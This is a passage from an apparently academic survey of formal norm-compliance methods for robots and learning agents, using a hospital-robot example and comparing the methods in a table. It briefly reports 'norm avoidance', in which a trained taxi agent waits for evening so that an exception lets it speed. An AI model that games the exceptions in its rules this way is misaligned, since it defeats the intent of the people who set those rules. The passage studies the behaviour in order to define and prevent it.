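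In *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2015), Guido Governatori argued that linear temporal logic misrepresents norms that depend on violations or permissions. Neufeld and colleagues agree that no formula in this logic faithfully expresses an obligation. A temporal formula describes what happens, but an obligation can be in force even when it is violated.

In temporal logic, the ban on entering the ward becomes G(¬enter), and the rule that a robot must sound the chime if it enters becomes G(enter → chime). The first formula implies the second, so the second adds nothing, and a robot that enters violates the combined specification whether or not it sounds the chime. If the hospital keeps only the second formula, a robot that enters with the chime on complies fully.

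The disinfection rule depends on whether the robot has permission to enter. The robot's history records that it entered, but not whether it had permission. Whoever writes the rule has to replace "has permission" with a list of every circumstance in which some rule permits entry, and revise that list whenever a related rule changes.

One reply is that an enforcement method only has to recognise violations, not express obligations. If each norm has its own formula and penalty, entering silently incurs two penalties and entering with the chime on incurs one. Kasenberg and Scheutz's weighted norms have the same advantage, since their robot can suspend the first norm and keep the second.

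This answers the objection about violations but not the one about permissions, because the formulas refer to labels and actions and cannot use another norm's conclusion. The hospital could have a defeasible logic derive the permissions first and pass them to the automata as extra labels. That should work, but it would bring back the theorem prover, and avoiding the computation it needs at every training step was one reason for using automata. Defeasible logic can also be extended with time. The types of deadline that Neufeld and colleagues use come from a 2007 paper by Governatori and others on temporal defeasible logic. In practice, either people or a prover must work out how the exceptions interact.

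### Arguments between stakeholders

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz uses a "judge" during training to decide which norms the agent has violated, based on arguments from several stakeholders. For example, an autonomous taxi must not stop on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis are exempt, and the police argue that the exemption lapses when there is a parking space nearby. The judge accepts every argument that no remaining argument attacks, rejects the arguments that those attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. If there is a space nearby, the judge accepts the police's argument and rejects the company's, so the ban still applies.

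The judge examines each norm separately and does not resolve conflicts between them. The agent chooses lexicographically, as in Neufeld's norm-guided learning, first minimizing expected violations and then maximizing reward.

At the quarantined ward, the alarm gives the judge an argument against r1, so r1 no longer applies. If nobody has supplied an argument against r2 or r3, both still apply, and the robot violates a norm whether it enters or not. It then compares how many violations each choice will lead to over time. If the totals are equal, it enters because that is faster.

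The departments might instead supply arguments against each other's rules. For example, the emergency department might argue that an alarm suspends the quarantine, while the infection-control team argues that a quarantine suspends the alarm duty. These arguments attack each other, so the judge consults a ranking of stakeholders. If infection control ranks higher, the robot must stay out. Ranking one department above the other settles every mutual attack between their arguments, which takes far less work than ranking pairs of rules but is much cruder. Without a ranking, the judge treats both norms as rejected, and the robot is free to do whatever is fastest.

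Alcaraz tested the method on a taxi in a ten-by-ten grid, with bans on speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi scored 77 out of a possible 79 without a violation. In another version, an operator could randomly reinstate a speed limit that an exception had lifted, and the taxi complied. In a third, a tolerant agent accepted one violation to take a shortcut across the pavement, while a strict agent did not.

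These tests show that agents can learn norms with nested exceptions. They provide little evidence about conflicts like the one at the ward, because all three norms are prohibitions and no two arguments in the tests attack each other. The tests therefore never required the ranking of stakeholders.

Speeding was allowed in the evening if the taxi had a passenger, and in one version of the game the taxi waited for evening so that it could speed. Alcaraz calls this undesirable behavior norm avoidance, and compares it to adopting a dog to get around a lockdown. By his definition, if outside events triggered an exception that lifted a norm, breaking that norm is legitimate only if the agent has no fully compliant route to its goal. If the agent itself lifted the norm, it must have done so on a compliant route to another goal, with no compliant alternative that would have left the norm in force.

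This offers an answer to the question Neufeld left open in 2022. A parent who speeds with a dying child did not cause the emergency and has no lawful way to arrive in time. But a robot that waits by a closed ward until it can follow a nurse inside could have taken the detour, so it is avoiding the norm.

### Four points of comparison

The table compares the methods on whether they always return a verdict, respect strict priority, produce explanations, and can be changed without retraining. A verdict here means an answer about entering the quarantined ward when the hospital has not compared r2 with r3.

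| Method | Always returns a verdict | Strict priority between norms | Explanation | Change without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic, as a filter | no | yes, if the conclusions are opposites | log of applied and defeated rules | yes |
| Weighted temporal norms | yes, except in a tie | no | list of suspended norms and their costs | yes, but the planner must start again |
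| Weak constraints | yes, except in a tie | yes, through levels | obligations in the answer set, and the constraints it breaks | yes |
| Olson calculus | yes, unless the dates are equal | by date only | proof from dated statements | yes |
| Restraining bolts | yes, except in a tie | no | list of violated formulas | no |
| Pinocchio pipeline | no; the learner decides | only with an added ordering of norms | graph of arguments for each norm | existing norms can be switched on or off; new ones need training |

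The explanations from the restraining bolts and the Pinocchio pipeline can show that an action broke a norm, but not why the learned values favoured it. Alcaraz suggests removing the stakeholders' arguments from the finished system to keep them private, so investigators would have to reconnect them after an accident.

Weak constraints do best on these four points, and they have also run as a filter in Pac-Man. Their weakness is that the solver's output doesn't show whether the hospital chose to rank r2 above r3 or the procedure for assigning levels did so by accident. To guard against this, the hospital could keep its list of explicit rankings alongside the levels. When two applicable rules conflict over an action and the list doesn't rank them, the supervisor could follow the levels and report the pair to a person for a decision.
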